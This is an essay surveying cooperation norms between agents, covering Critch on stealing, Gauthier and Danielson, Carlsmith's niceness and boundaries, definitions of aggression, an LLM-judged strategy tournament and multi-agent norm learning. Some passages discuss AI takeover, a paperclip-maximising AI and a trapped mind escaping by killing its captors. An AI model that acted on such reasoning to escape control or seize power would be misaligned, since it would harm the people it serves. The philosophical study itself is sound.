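Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it left them. Even a bacterium dies if its chemical pathways interfere with each other too much, and computer programs crash if they overwrite each other's memory. A civilization whose members openly hold that stealing is good is much harder to describe than one whose members hold that it is bad, since they would have to use much of what they had to guard the rest. Critch expects intelligent beings to notice this difference and to expect others to notice it, so "stealing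 is bad" becomes the obvious answer for anyone trying to give the same answer as everyone else.

A large population makes this answer easier to predict. If each respondent independently had a 60% chance of saying "bad", "bad" would be the majority answer in a group of 11 about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. Respondents who are trying to agree should converge even more, because each has a reason to switch to whichever answer seems slightly ahead.

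The argument also applies between groups. A city needs its households not to rob each other, a country needs the same of its cities, and a league of civilizations would need the same of its members. Critch calls such a norm scale-invariant. He expects such norms to spread because they help groups combine into larger ones, which then hold more of the population whose answers count. By the same reasoning, he concludes that it is bad for one civilization to invade another or force its values on that civilization. He thinks a civilization should probably still spend something on self-defence, though he doesn't know how much.

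Some civilizations might forbid stealing among themselves but rob outsiders. Critch gives two answers to this objection. First, such a civilization already recognises that stealing is bad among those it cooperates with, and has only failed to apply the principle between civilizations. Second, it could still work out what most other civilizations would say about stealing, even if it went on robbing them.

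This second answer relies on a distinction between recognising a norm, endorsing it and adhering to it. People recognise a norm when they know it is the answer others would converge on, endorse it when they tell others it is good, which a hypocrite can do, and adhere to it when they act on it, at least to some degree. Critch knew communities where most people were having premarital sex, but where anyone asked to match the majority's answer would have said it was bad. He claims that the norm against stealing is widely recognised, not that most civilizations obey it or that groups never gain by invading each other.

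So the argument, even if correct, gives a thief no motive to stop. But it does help strangers who have never exchanged code, because they need a rule that each can expect the other to know, and a ban on robbery is a better candidate than anyone's detailed theory of fair shares. A party that breaks such a rule cannot easily claim it didn't know others would object.

The answer could also be wrong. Critch describes a population in which 10% say "good" and 20% say "bad", both for simple reasons, while 70% say "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We would see only the simple reasons and guess "bad". He thinks this unlikely for stealing but cannot rule it out.

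### Insiders and outsiders

A commenter on Critch's essay objected that the question combines robbing insiders with robbing outsiders. The commenter argued that a civilization that robs only outsiders would find it more natural to ask about the two separately, and would expect agreement that robbing insiders is bad and robbing outsiders is good. Critch replied that robbing another group is just stealing at the next level up, because the groups are themselves members of a larger system that can flourish through trade or perish through internal conflict. He conceded that if beings had to say whether robbing insiders or outsiders was better, they might converge on outsiders.

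His reply works best where the groups depend on a larger system. Two trading cities both suffer if raids close the road between them. But if one city can conquer the other and run it at a profit, conquest is another way of building a larger system, and the conqueror may not need the victim's consent. The commenter who made the objection also pointed out that law enforcement becomes harder at larger scales, so even if a norm of peace is useful at every level, it may be harder to establish between nations than between neighbours.

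The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned whether stealing would matter to every civilization. He regularly shuts down coding agents, which are AI programs that write software, and takes back the resources he gave them. He imagined a civilization that had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war, and whose members were all agents serving one central superintelligence. They might think stealing is good because asking permission wastes time, or they might never think about it. On this view, stealing became a moral issue for people because they can't avoid having different values, and because a person who takes something can't create loyal helpers to make full use of it.

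Critch answered that if a user constantly takes over what an agent produces, it makes more sense to treat the two as one larger agent, so nobody has crossed a boundary. That may be right for a coding tool, but the answer depends heavily on where the boundaries already are. Another commenter suggested that shutting down today's coding agents is not stealing under Critch's definition because they have no resource rights to violate. The exception for stable predation works similarly. If an army takes a third of a village's harvest every autumn, the villagers come to expect it, and the army no longer upsets anyone's expectations about who controls the grain. A norm defined this way protects boundaries that others already respect, so it offers the least protection to those who have never had any.

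### The strong and the weak

The same commenter doubted that coordination gives a vastly stronger party any reason for restraint. Norms clearly make sense between parties that are not too far apart in power and can respond to each other's behaviour. It is less clear why a being that is to humans as humans are to grass should hold back. As the first section showed, repeated play gives the stronger party no reason for restraint if the weaker party cannot retaliate hard enough.

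Critch suggests that sentient beings would want a norm against exploiting the powerless as a kind of insurance, in case they became powerless themselves. He calls this a speculation. We can put it in a simple formula. Let w be the chance that a party will one day be weak, L what it would lose to exploitation then, and G what it would gain by exploiting others while strong. It should favour the norm if

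wL > (1 − w)G.

If L is ten times G, a chance of weakness w above 1/11 is enough. The reason for restraint shrinks to nothing as w falls to zero, so the insurance appeals least to the parties whose restraint matters most. Another commenter replied that no powerful outsider has yet come to protect the sentient beings that people mistreat on Earth, and that we are likely to meet expansionist civilizations first.

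David Gauthier's theory has the same gap, since his constrained maximisers owe nothing to someone who has nothing to offer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with two men called Big and Little. Each can create one happy day for himself or two for the other. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. Under Gauthier's theory, a selfish Big would burn Little, because three days are better than the two Little could give him. If Little could offer only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2. Carlsmith objects that this makes a being's moral standing depend on its power. Severely disabled people, future generations and animals would have no protection unless somebody powerful happened to care about them.

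A defender of Gauthier can reply that Gauthier was explaining why selfish people should keep agreements, not everything we owe each other. Carlsmith thinks Gauthier's account contains something important about cooperation, but it cannot justify a minimum standard of restraint toward everyone.

John Rawls tried to remove the advantage of the strong by imagining people who choose the rules of their society without knowing their own position in it. In the formula, nobody can then set w at zero. But Big already knows that he is Big, so he will accept the result only if he cares about being fair to Little, and that concern cannot come from self-interest.

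In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith starts from such a concern, which he calls niceness. Clippy is an imagined AI, made famous by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that cares only about making paperclips and would take people apart for their atoms. Carlsmith takes up another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, in which a man is trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose values he rejects. The man could escape by killing them all, but a nice person wouldn't. The aliens don't want to die, and that is itself a reason not to kill them, even if they could never do anything for him in return. Other reasons can outweigh this one, and niceness doesn't require adopting everyone's preferences, which would mean serving sadists too.

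Concern for the other party is the only reason to refrain from aggression that still holds when the other side is powerless and nobody is watching. It also has the most obvious weakness, because an agent without that concern has no reason to act on it. Yudkowsky thinks that niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and would not arise in an AI by default. A party that does care can refrain from aggression toward Clippy, but it can't count on Clippy to do the same.

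### Boundaries between agents with different values

Someone who cares about others might still want to run their lives, so Carlsmith adds respect for boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home and property. Within their own boundaries, people may do things that others consider pointless. Carlsmith imagines a group of people who obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend nearly all their money on making paperclips. A utilitarian who wanted every resource to produce as much happiness as possible would have a reason to interfere, but a liberal would leave them alone, just as liberals leave stamp collectors and Mormons alone.

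Carlsmith then imagines the group growing. Its members work harder and coordinate better than everyone else, and all their dealings are honest. In a few decades they will own most of the world's resources, and most of the future will consist of paperclips, though everyone else will keep a secure and generous share. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he distinguishes between competing with people who want different things, defending oneself against attackers, and attacking others to get what one wants. Only an attack gives the other side the special permissions of self-defence. A man may kill five people who break into his house to kill him, if he has to, but he may not run over five pedestrians to reach a hospital in time to save his own life.

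The floor differs most clearly from the second position here, because under that position having the wrong disposition is enough to lose protection. Under the floor, the paperclip makers keep their protection, however strange their values are, because they haven't attacked anyone. Carlsmith warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for violence, the more they are asking for either constant violence or a world in which everyone has the same values.

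Boundaries do not protect everything that happens inside them. Parents may not torture their children behind closed doors, and Carlsmith accepts that outsiders may sometimes cross a national border to stop atrocities. Intervening in such cases is consistent with refraining from aggression because the abuser attacked first, even though the victim was someone else. But an invader can abuse this exception by claiming to be rescuing people. Carlsmith admits that other questions are hard to settle too, such as whether wild animals have a right to their territory, or how far a state may tax rich paperclip makers to help the poor.

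Carlsmith would extend the same tolerance to AI systems with unusual values, if people come to share the world with them and they keep the peace. Many people in AI safety expect either humans or AIs to end up with all the power, which would leave little practical need for compromise. Carlsmith thinks humans and AIs may have roughly comparable power for a time, when fair treatment could give AIs a reason to work with people instead of against them. But he doesn't think peace is enough for a good future. Everyone could respect every boundary and the world could still lose love, joy and even consciousness, if nobody who valued them had the power to preserve them.

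### Tolerating the intolerant

The paperclip makers respect everyone else's boundaries. A group that openly plans to abolish those boundaries as soon as it can is a harder case. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that a tolerant society must claim the right to suppress such groups, by force if necessary, because they may otherwise destroy it.

Rawls set a stricter condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As Medina quotes him in *Militant Intolerant People*, a society may restrict an intolerant sect only when tolerant citizens "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Otherwise the sect keeps its freedom even if it rejects equal liberty and would deny others the same freedom, so Rawls's tolerance does not depend on getting tolerance back. Tolerance does require power, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines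 it as deliberately not using one's power to suppress something one dislikes. A sect too weak to suppress anybody therefore cannot be tolerant in this sense.

Rawls hoped that intolerant groups would become more tolerant if they lived under free institutions and could not impose their will immediately. Medina doubts this. Life on the fringes of society may make their members more radical, and some will accept a truce only until they expect to win. Extremist parties in Germany's Weimar Republic and in the Second Spanish Republic used their freedom to compete for power and helped bring down both republics. The United States, by contrast, has survived a civil war and two world wars without permanently giving up free speech. Medina thinks its longer constitutional tradition may explain the difference.

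Medina also criticises a later change in Rawls's view. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls would let a government restrict political speech only in a constitutional crisis so severe that free institutions could no longer protect themselves. The US Supreme Court's test in *Brandenburg* allows a government to act earlier, when a speaker intends to incite imminent violence and is likely to succeed. Medina argues that under Rawls's condition a militant group could prepare for years before anyone was allowed to stop it.

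Defenders of the floor face the same problem of timing, because a party that waits for an attack may by then be too weak to resist it. In the last section's example of a shift in power, the declining party loses at least 6.4 points by keeping the floor instead of attacking at once, and it loses more if the shift is larger. The floor rules out only aggression, so a threatened party can still build up its defences, form alliances or refuse to sell weapons to its rival. These measures can slow a dangerous shift or make an attack less worthwhile, but they won't always be enough. When they aren't, a party can keep the floor only by accepting a real risk of defeat, and anyone who defends the floor on practical grounds alone should be willing to make an exception.

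### What counts as aggression

All of this assumes that parties can tell who attacked first, and governments have struggled even to agree on what an attack is. As Wilmshurst recounts in *Definition of Aggression*, the negotiators who drafted the United Nations Charter in 1945 rejected proposals to define the term. The Soviet Union proposed a definition in 1950, the year the Korean War began. A special rapporteur of the International Law Commission, which drafts legal texts for the UN, concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". Three special committees then failed to agree on one. Some governments feared that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete and therefore misleading.

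A fourth committee finally succeeded in defining aggression in 1974. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of aggression* covers a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territory or political independence of another. Using force first, in breach of the Charter, is prima facie evidence of aggression, which is enough unless there is good reason to conclude otherwise. The Security Council may find such a reason, for instance that the acts were not serious enough. Crimes of War, a website on the laws of war, calls this test "perhaps circular", because one has to know whether a first use of force was lawful before one can know whether it was aggression.

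The negotiators also argued about which acts to count as aggression. Wilmshurst reports that the list includes blockading a country's ports, and that landlocked states wanted it to include cutting off their access to the sea. Others worried that a coastal state would be labelled an aggressor for protecting its fish stocks from foreign fleets. Sending armed bands into another country counts, but the negotiators dropped wording about organising and supporting such bands because they could not agree on it. The definition also leaves out threats, although a threat can coerce a state without any use of force. The definition was meant mainly to help the Security Council decide whether a state had committed aggression, but the Council has rarely, if ever, used it for that.

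Most psychology researchers instead define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who does not want to be harmed, according to Noba's *Aggression and Violence*. By this definition, a homeowner who hits a burglar is aggressive, even though the burglar started it. An agent that borrows a rival's idle computing time overnight is not aggressive if it sincerely believes it is allowed to. By Critch's definition of stealing, the same borrowing might count as theft on the first night, when it surprises the owner, but not after a year, when the owner has come to expect it.

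These disagreements affect the practical case for the floor, because its supporters still have to judge whether a stranger has attacked, even if they don't have to judge what it is like. If they were wrong about attacks 5% of the time and struck back at once, two of them would fight in 9.75% of their meetings, just like the agents that judged dispositions. At an error rate of 1%, they would fight in 1.99%. The floor prevents fights between norm-keepers only to the extent that attacks are easier to recognise than dispositions. Attacks usually are easier to recognise when tanks cross a border, but the owner of a computer network who finds a stranger in it may have to guess at the stranger's intentions to tell a theft from a test or an honest mistake.

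## How to treat those who cooperate with everyone

Suppose our two software agents meet a third that never seizes anything and never retaliates. A party that refrains from aggression toward everyone has to leave it alone. Conditional cooperators all cooperate with each other and defect against exploiters, but they differ in how they treat the harmless agent. Some would rob it, some would treat it like any other cooperator, and some would punish whoever robbed it.

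### The reciprocal cooperator

David Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, so it spares the third agent. The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), thought this irrational, because the third agent will hold back in any case and sparing it gives up 2 points without gaining anything. Danielson's alternative, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on getting cooperation in return. PrudentBot, the program that defects against unconditional cooperators, behaves similarly.

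Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares the two rules to two merchants, one who always sells at a fair price and one who does so only if the buyer bargains. The table follows this analysis and assumes that the players know each other's rules and meet once.

| Partner's rule | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | Cooperates | Defects |
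| Cooperate only with cooperators | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Cooperate only with defectors | Defects | Defects |
| Defect against everyone | Defects | Defects |

The two rules differ only in the first row, where the reciprocal cooperator gets 5 points and the constrained maximiser gets 3. If unconditional cooperators make up a tenth of the population, the reciprocal cooperator is ahead by 0.2 points per encounter on average. But unconditional cooperators get nothing when they meet a reciprocal cooperator, which makes them more likely to die out, and once they do, the reciprocal cooperator loses its lead.

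In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) later let different kinds of reciprocal agent evolve together in computer models. In some models, the agents' preferences went through unstable cycles. In others, cooperators exploited fellow cooperators, and hierarchies formed. Danielson concluded that reciprocity is necessary for the best level of cooperation but does not guarantee it.

### The moral objection

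Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson answered by asking what kind of society each rule would produce. Exploiters live off unconditional cooperators, so constrained maximisers help exploiters survive by sparing unconditional cooperators, while reciprocal cooperators drive out both groups. In this debate, reciprocal cooperators were compared to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in the fields so that the foxes will starve.

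Philipps thinks the argument fails when we replace the rabbits with people. By the same logic, a state could expel asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis would have nobody to attack. Jeremy Bentham similarly defended moneylenders who charged extreme interest, arguing that they taught careless borrowers to look after themselves. German liberals accepted this argument and left usury out of the criminal code of 1871, but legislators soon put it back.

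Danielson's argument also shows no benefit to the victims, since an unconditional cooperator gets 0 from a reciprocal cooperator, the same as it gets from an exploiter. At best, the argument shows that a population may end up with fewer exploiters if someone else exploits the unconditional cooperators first.

Philipps also doubts that the rule is more rational. Bargaining takes time, and the sociologist Max Weber thought that department stores with fixed, low prices had greatly helped American capitalism, although the idea of fixed prices came from religious and moral convictions. The rule also creates a problem when two reciprocal cooperators meet. Each would cooperate with a partner that reciprocates, but neither can safely go first, because the other is ready to exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Philipps suggests that two players who follow the same rule should cooperate by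 default when the rule does not settle what they should do.

Someone who finds the reciprocal cooperator monstrous could also adopt a rule of defecting against such cooperators. Philipps points out that this rule has to depend on how a partner treats others, and that it would need support from other rules to survive. In 1994 it was only a theoretical possibility.

### Nine written strategies

Glass tested rules of this kind against each other in the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, in which players submit their strategies in ordinary prose. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps them all, and the other player has no say. A language model reads both strategies and determines which choice the dictator's strategy requires. Each strategy plays every other strategy and a copy of itself, in both roles.

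Glass assumes that v units are worth ln(1 + v) points, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Sixty units are then worth 4.111 points and thirty are worth 3.434, so a dictator who shares gives up 0.677 points and the recipient gains 3.434. The recipient's gain is about 5.07 times the dictator's loss, so a strategy can share with five more players to win one more player's share and still come out slightly ahead.

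Once two players have been in both roles, each has one of four totals:

- 7.55 points if it took and the other shared
- 6.87 if both shared
- 4.11 if both took
- 3.43 if it shared and the other took

These totals make a prisoner's dilemma, though one in which the temptation to defect is small compared with the gain from cooperating.

| Strategy | What it does as dictator | Toward Generous | Total points |
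|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares if the other would share with it | Shares | 59.1 |
| Cooperation Coalition | Takes from the selfish and from anyone too generous to them | Takes | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treats the other as the other would treat an unconditional cooperator | Shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional Cooperator | Shares with those who share only with reciprocators | Takes | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Shares with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | Shares | 55.6 |
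| Universalizability | Shares if copies of the other would share with each other | Shares | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Shares if the other's choices depend on its partner in a non-trivial way | Takes | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always shares | Shares | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always takes | Takes | 40.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions behind these totals. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78. All the disagreements were about how one conditional strategy should classify another.

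### Why both unconditional strategies do badly

Mirror weakly dominates Generous, meaning that it never does worse against any opponent and does better against at least one. Both get 6.87 points from partners that share with everyone, but Mirror gets 4.11 from Selfish while Generous gets 3.43. Mirror also gets 6.87 from the Coalition, the Conditional Cooperator and Intelligence, all of which take from Generous.

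Cooperation Coalition weakly dominates Selfish. The Coalition shares only with players that share with it, and it takes from Generous just as Selfish does. But Selfish gets 4.11 points from every opponent except Generous, because no other player shares with it, while the Coalition gets 6.87 or more from most of them.

Even so, universal selfishness is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone else submits Selfish, a conditional strategy would also get 4.11, so nobody gains by switching. Glass argues that sensible authors would still avoid Selfish. An author who sees even a small chance of meeting each of the nine strategies expects more from the Coalition than from Selfish, and more from Mirror than from Generous.

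### Punishing the generous or protecting them

Mirror follows Gauthier's rule, and the entry called Conditional Cooperator treats both unconditional strategies as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. By Danielson's reasoning, the Conditional Cooperator should have beaten Mirror, because it gained 0.68 points by taking from Generous. Instead it finished 2.8 points behind, because Chivalry shared with Mirror and took from the Conditional Cooperator. If we remove Chivalry and recalculate the totals, the Conditional Cooperator beats Mirror by 0.68 points and the Coalition beats Mirror by 2.7. A single opponent that defends unconditional cooperators can therefore determine whether exploiting them is an advantage.

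Chivalry and the Coalition both follow second-order norms, as PrudentBot does. The Coalition's norm stops the drift toward unconditional cooperation that leaves tit for tat open to exploiters. With even one Coalition player present, Generous earns at least 3.43 points less than conditional cooperators that share with the Coalition, so it can no longer spread by drift.

Chivalry leaves unconditional cooperators in place and penalizes players who exploit them. An exploiter gains 0.68 points by taking from an unconditional cooperator and loses 3.43 points for each Chivalry player that responds by taking. Exploitation therefore yields a net gain only if there are more than 5.07 unconditional cooperators for every Chivalry player.

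The two norms agree about ordinary cases: both require sharing with cooperators and taking from the selfish. But Chivalry shares with Generous, which counts as supporting exploiters under the Coalition's norm, and the Coalition takes from Generous, which counts as robbing the innocent under Chivalry's. When the two meet, they take from each other because of this disagreement, even though Generous isn't there, and each gets 4.11 points instead of 6.87. Glass thinks a first meeting between two civilizations might fail in this way, with each side correctly seeing that the other breaks its rules. If players could punish by giving a little less instead of nothing, they would lose less than a tenth as many points in this kind of dispute.

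In practice, the enforcing norm also penalizes players there is little reason to punish. The Coalition took from Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence, although all three take from Selfish. Its text defines a strategy as too generous unless its sharing depends on the partner's willingness to share with conditional cooperators. These three base their sharing on something else, such as whether the partner seems kind.

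### Two stable populations

Glass then let the mix of strategies change according to how well each one did. At each step, a strategy's new share of the population was proportional to

e^(20 × its average points per encounter),

and the process continued until the shares settled. From 2,000 random starting mixes, it always ended in one of two places.

| | Enforcement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of starting mixes | 79.6% | 20.4% |
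| Mirror | 1/3 | 30.0% |
| Cooperation Coalition | 1/3 | 0.8% |
| Conditional Cooperator | 1/3 | almost none |
| Chivalry | almost none | 18.8% |
| Generous, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability | almost none | 16.8% each |

Nearly everyone shares in both populations, and total welfare is only 0.3% lower under protection, but the populations differ in who survives. An unconditional cooperator that entered the enforcement population would average 4.6 points per encounter, compared with 6.87 for the residents.

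Enforcement wins more often because the Coalition exploits more players than Chivalry does. If all nine strategies start out equally common, the Coalition averages 6.56 points and Chivalry 6.41. The formula turns this difference into a factor of e^(20 × 0.15), so the Coalition is about 20 times as common as Chivalry after one step. For protection to win, Chivalry's starting share usually has to exceed 1.3 times the Coalition's by more than 10 percentage points. A large number of Conditional Cooperators also helps Chivalry, which takes from them while they share with it, but they then die out.

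These percentages depend on drawing the starting mixes evenly from all possible combinations of nine strategies, and nobody knows how common such rules are among real parties. The payoff threshold is more informative, because we can see where it comes from. In the sharpest form of the protection equilibrium, Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous each make up a fifth of the population. A Coalition player that enters takes from every type except Mirror, so it keeps the shares it would have given to the other four types, but it loses Chivalry's share. It does worse than the residents only if one share received is worth more than four shares given, so protection is stable only if the exchange rate is above 4. With the logarithmic formula, this requires an endowment of more than about 26 units. With a smaller endowment, enforcement is the only stable outcome.

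Cooperation of any kind requires an exchange rate above 1. If a player values 60 units twice as much as 30, the dictator loses as much by sharing as the recipient gains, so the rate is 1 and mutual sharing is no better than mutual taking. Glass's results therefore depend on players valuing each additional unit less than the last, which may not be true of an agent that always wants more.

### What an altruist should submit

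How submitting Generous affects everyone's points depends partly on how other authors respond. If their responses are ignored, Generous seems a natural choice for an author who cares about everyone's points. Giving to a player that will never return the favour loses the giver 0.68 points and produces 3.43, which appeals to anyone who gives total welfare more than about 20% of the weight in their decisions. To account for the responses, Glass assumed that all the authors who care only about total welfare submit the same strategy, let the others adapt, and measured the welfare of the whole field.

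Generous came eighth out of nine, ahead of only Selfish, whether altruists made up 5% or half of the authors. Other authors responded with strategies that exploited it, and it did nothing to discourage them. The Coalition came first every time, but Chivalry and Mirror were within 0.001 points of it, so an altruist can produce almost as much welfare without exploiting anyone harmless.

Altruistic authors can also destroy the population in which unconditional cooperators survive. If about 11% of authors care only about total welfare and the rest care only about themselves, protection is no longer stable and enforcement takes over.

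### How much depends on the set-up

Glass worked alone and chose the nine strategies, and the ranking changes when we remove one of them. Like the results of Axelrod's tournaments, the ranking holds only for the particular set of strategies entered. The players also had nearly perfect information about each other. Each text was complete and sincere, and the model that read it also carried it out. Outside the game, a party has to investigate the other side, which may be adjusting its behaviour to look good.

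The language model also settled the problem that Philipps found with two reciprocal cooperators. When Mirror meets its own copy, the rule "share if the other would share with me" is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. The model chose sharing because it interpreted the author as favouring cooperation. Two real parties may have no third party to interpret their rules for them.

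Every player is also the recipient in half its encounters, so even the most selfish author has a reason to care how dictators behave. With these payoffs, a player benefits from a general norm of sharing only if it expects to be the recipient more than about 16% of the time.

Finally, a recipient that gets nothing in this game is no worse off than before, so "taking" here means withholding a gift, and a player could follow the Coalition's rule without ever attacking anyone. Robbing a harmless software agent for being too lenient is aggression, even if it produces the same pattern of payoffs.

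Our agents could express the same disapproval by refusing to deal with the lenient third agent. In the optional prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where walking away gives both sides 2 points, the lenient agent and the agent that refused would each lose 1 point, so an agent that left the refusing to others would do better. Punishing exploiters raises the same problem. In the model in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, some cooperators give up part of their payoff to punish defectors and others do not. When everyone mixes freely, the cooperators who don't punish displace the punishers they need to survive, and the defectors win. The punishers win when players interact only with their neighbours and the fines are large enough. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators and Glass's Coalition don't lose by punishing, because they profit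 from the players they punish, but this is also what makes them objectionable.

### When unconditional norms help

Unconditional cooperation looks more useful in a model by Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*. They wanted to know what could keep people cooperating when nobody is watching. Members of a group can each pay a cost c to produce a larger benefit b, which the group divides. Anyone whom others see defecting gets no share, but about half of all actions go unseen, and each agent knows its own chance p that somebody will see it. It cooperates if

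p × (the average share) ≥ (1 − π)c,

where π describes how far it has internalised the norm. An agent with π = 0 simply calculates. If a share is worth twice the cost, it cooperates only when p is at least 1/2. An agent with π = 1 cooperates even if nobody can see it. In agents called norm internalisers, π moves toward 1 as long as most of the group cooperates, and otherwise toward 0. Groups also compete, and the more successful ones grow or defeat their rivals.

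The researchers compared populations that started with 2% internalisers with populations that started with 2% plain unconditional cooperators. When b was between about 3 and 3.5 times c, the populations with internalisers usually had at least twice as much cooperation, not counting the 5% that happened by mistake. Internalisers made up only about 10% of the population where they had the greatest effect, and most of the increase came from the other agents. The more cooperators a group has, the larger the share a defector stands to lose. If a share rises from twice to three times the cost, a calculating agent will cooperate whenever p is at least 1/3.

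This explains why unconditional giving helped here but did harm in Glass's tournament, where Generous gave 30 units to every exploiter it met. Here, an internaliser contributes to a common pool from which known defectors get nothing, so its contribution increases what they lose by defecting. Unconditional giving is much safer when someone else prevents exploiters from receiving the proceeds.

Internalisers' cooperation is still partly conditional, though. They ignore whether anyone is watching, but they follow the majority, so they stop cooperating in a group of defectors. This pushed groups towards either high or low cooperation. In one version of the model, mostly cooperative groups stayed that way from one period to the next 96% of the time if more than 20% of their members were internalisers, and 76% of the time otherwise. Following the majority also helped internalisers survive when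 cooperation was low, whereas plain unconditional cooperators would have kept contributing while others did not. Internalisers did worst when cooperation was high, because they then cooperated even when nobody could see them, while calculating agents gained by defecting unseen. Their numbers fell, cooperation eventually fell too, and the cycle began again.

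## When each side has its own idea of a breach

In most of the games so far, the players agree on which move is cooperative. Two parties that disagree about this can end up in conflict even if both mean to cooperate, as in the first section's dispute over idle computing time.

Suppose the first of two agents thinks their promise allows it to borrow the second's idle computing time every third night. The second keeps that time in reserve for urgent jobs and regards borrowing it as theft. When the first agent borrows, it gets the usual 5 points and the second gets 0. On other nights, each gets 3. Both readings of the promise are efficient, because under either one, neither agent could do better without the other doing worse.

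Suppose each agent plays grim trigger according to its own reading. Both hold back for two nights. On the third night, the first agent borrows. The second sees this as theft, so it seizes on the fourth night. The first believes it kept its word and sees the seizure as an attack, so both seize from the fifth night on.

| Total after 12 nights | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody borrows | 36 | 36 |
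| The first borrows every third night | 44 | 24 |
| Each enforces its own reading | 19 | 19 |

Both agents would have done better under either reading. Tit for tat delays the collapse by only one night, because the first agent's retaliation on night five is followed by its next borrowing on night six. Generous tit for tat forgives occasional mistakes, but this one recurs every third night, and forgiving it every time amounts to accepting the first agent's reading.

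### Several fair outcomes

The two agents in this example have identical positions in the game, so the payoffs give the first no special claim to borrow. Stastny and colleagues point out that in symmetric games like this, every impartial principle leads to the same outcome, if necessary through a coin toss that both players can see. Asymmetric games are harder because impartial principles can lead to different outcomes. In Stastny and colleagues' matching game from the first section, maximising the total selects B, which gives the players 4 and 1, while helping the worse-off player selects S, which gives them 2 each. Maximising the product of the two payoffs selects a coin toss between B and S, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either B or S alone.

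Stastny and colleagues call a clash between principles of this kind normative disagreement. The term does not cover conflicts in which no impartial principle supports one side's demand, as when two players could get 15 and 10 but the second insists on an outcome that gives them 1 and 11.

The researchers trained learning agents on four repeated games to see how such disagreement affects them. The prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game each had one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a player who takes the other's coin gains 1 point and the other loses 2. The other two games were the matching game and an asymmetric Coin Game. In the asymmetric version, players could collect some coins only together, which produced the largest total but favoured one of them. A principle that gives weight to equality would let the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin alone.

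Some agents learned by a method called LOLA, which accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Others used a form of tit for tat called amTFT. An amTFT agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen measure of joint welfare and another that minimises the opponent's reward. It switches to the second when it detects a defection.

In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents usually cooperated even with partners trained separately. In the asymmetric games, separately trained partners did slightly worse if they followed the same principle and much worse if they followed different ones. In the asymmetric Coin Game, amTFT agents punished some moves as defections even though the partner was following an impartial principle. In the matching game, they did not treat the mismatch as defection, but they had no other way to respond to it and kept failing to match.

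### Agents that can change norms

Stastny and colleagues then gave amTFT a set of welfare measures instead of one. When the other agent departs from the expected behaviour, the new version first checks whether that agent is following a different measure. If so, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only if the behaviour looks like real defection. The researchers call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms in different circumstances. In the matching game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no measure in common, and making even one agent adaptive helped.

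The drawback of flexibility is that an agent that accepts either outcome gets the other side's favourite whenever the other side accepts only that. The table shows what two firms can expect in the matching game if two flexible agents settle on B and S equally often.

| | Second firm's agent insists on S | Second firm's agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| First firm's agent insists on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
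| First firm's agent accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each firm does best by insisting when the other is flexible and being flexible when the other insists. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, or chicken. The firms now face their bargaining problem earlier, when they decide how flexible to make their agents.

Later work has looked for the same problem in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the models are surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma but do poorly in a matching game like this one, though they improve if they predict the other's move before choosing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a case without any conflict of interest. Its researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move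 left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Without this training, the same models failed in only 2 of 40.

Stastny and colleagues' adaptive agents also had an advantage that strangers lack, because their designers gave them a list of possible norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can discover a norm by themselves. A newcomer joined two agents that followed an arbitrary rule while debating exam questions, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others refused to share their reasoning.

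Newcomers that had only a memory of their last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rule, even with a frontier model. Adding components for inferring norms helped, but the results varied greatly with the kind of rule. When the other agents also had harmless habits, newcomers copied these along with the rule, even when the researchers penalised the copying. Everyday norms should be easier than invented ones, because models already know many of them. But an agent that cannot tell a rule from a habit may still see breaches where there are none.

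### Reputation and justified punishment

Bystanders might be able to settle who started a conflict. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others. Models of it usually give each player a good or bad reputation. A strategy determines how players treat partners with each reputation, and a social norm determines which acts earn which reputation.

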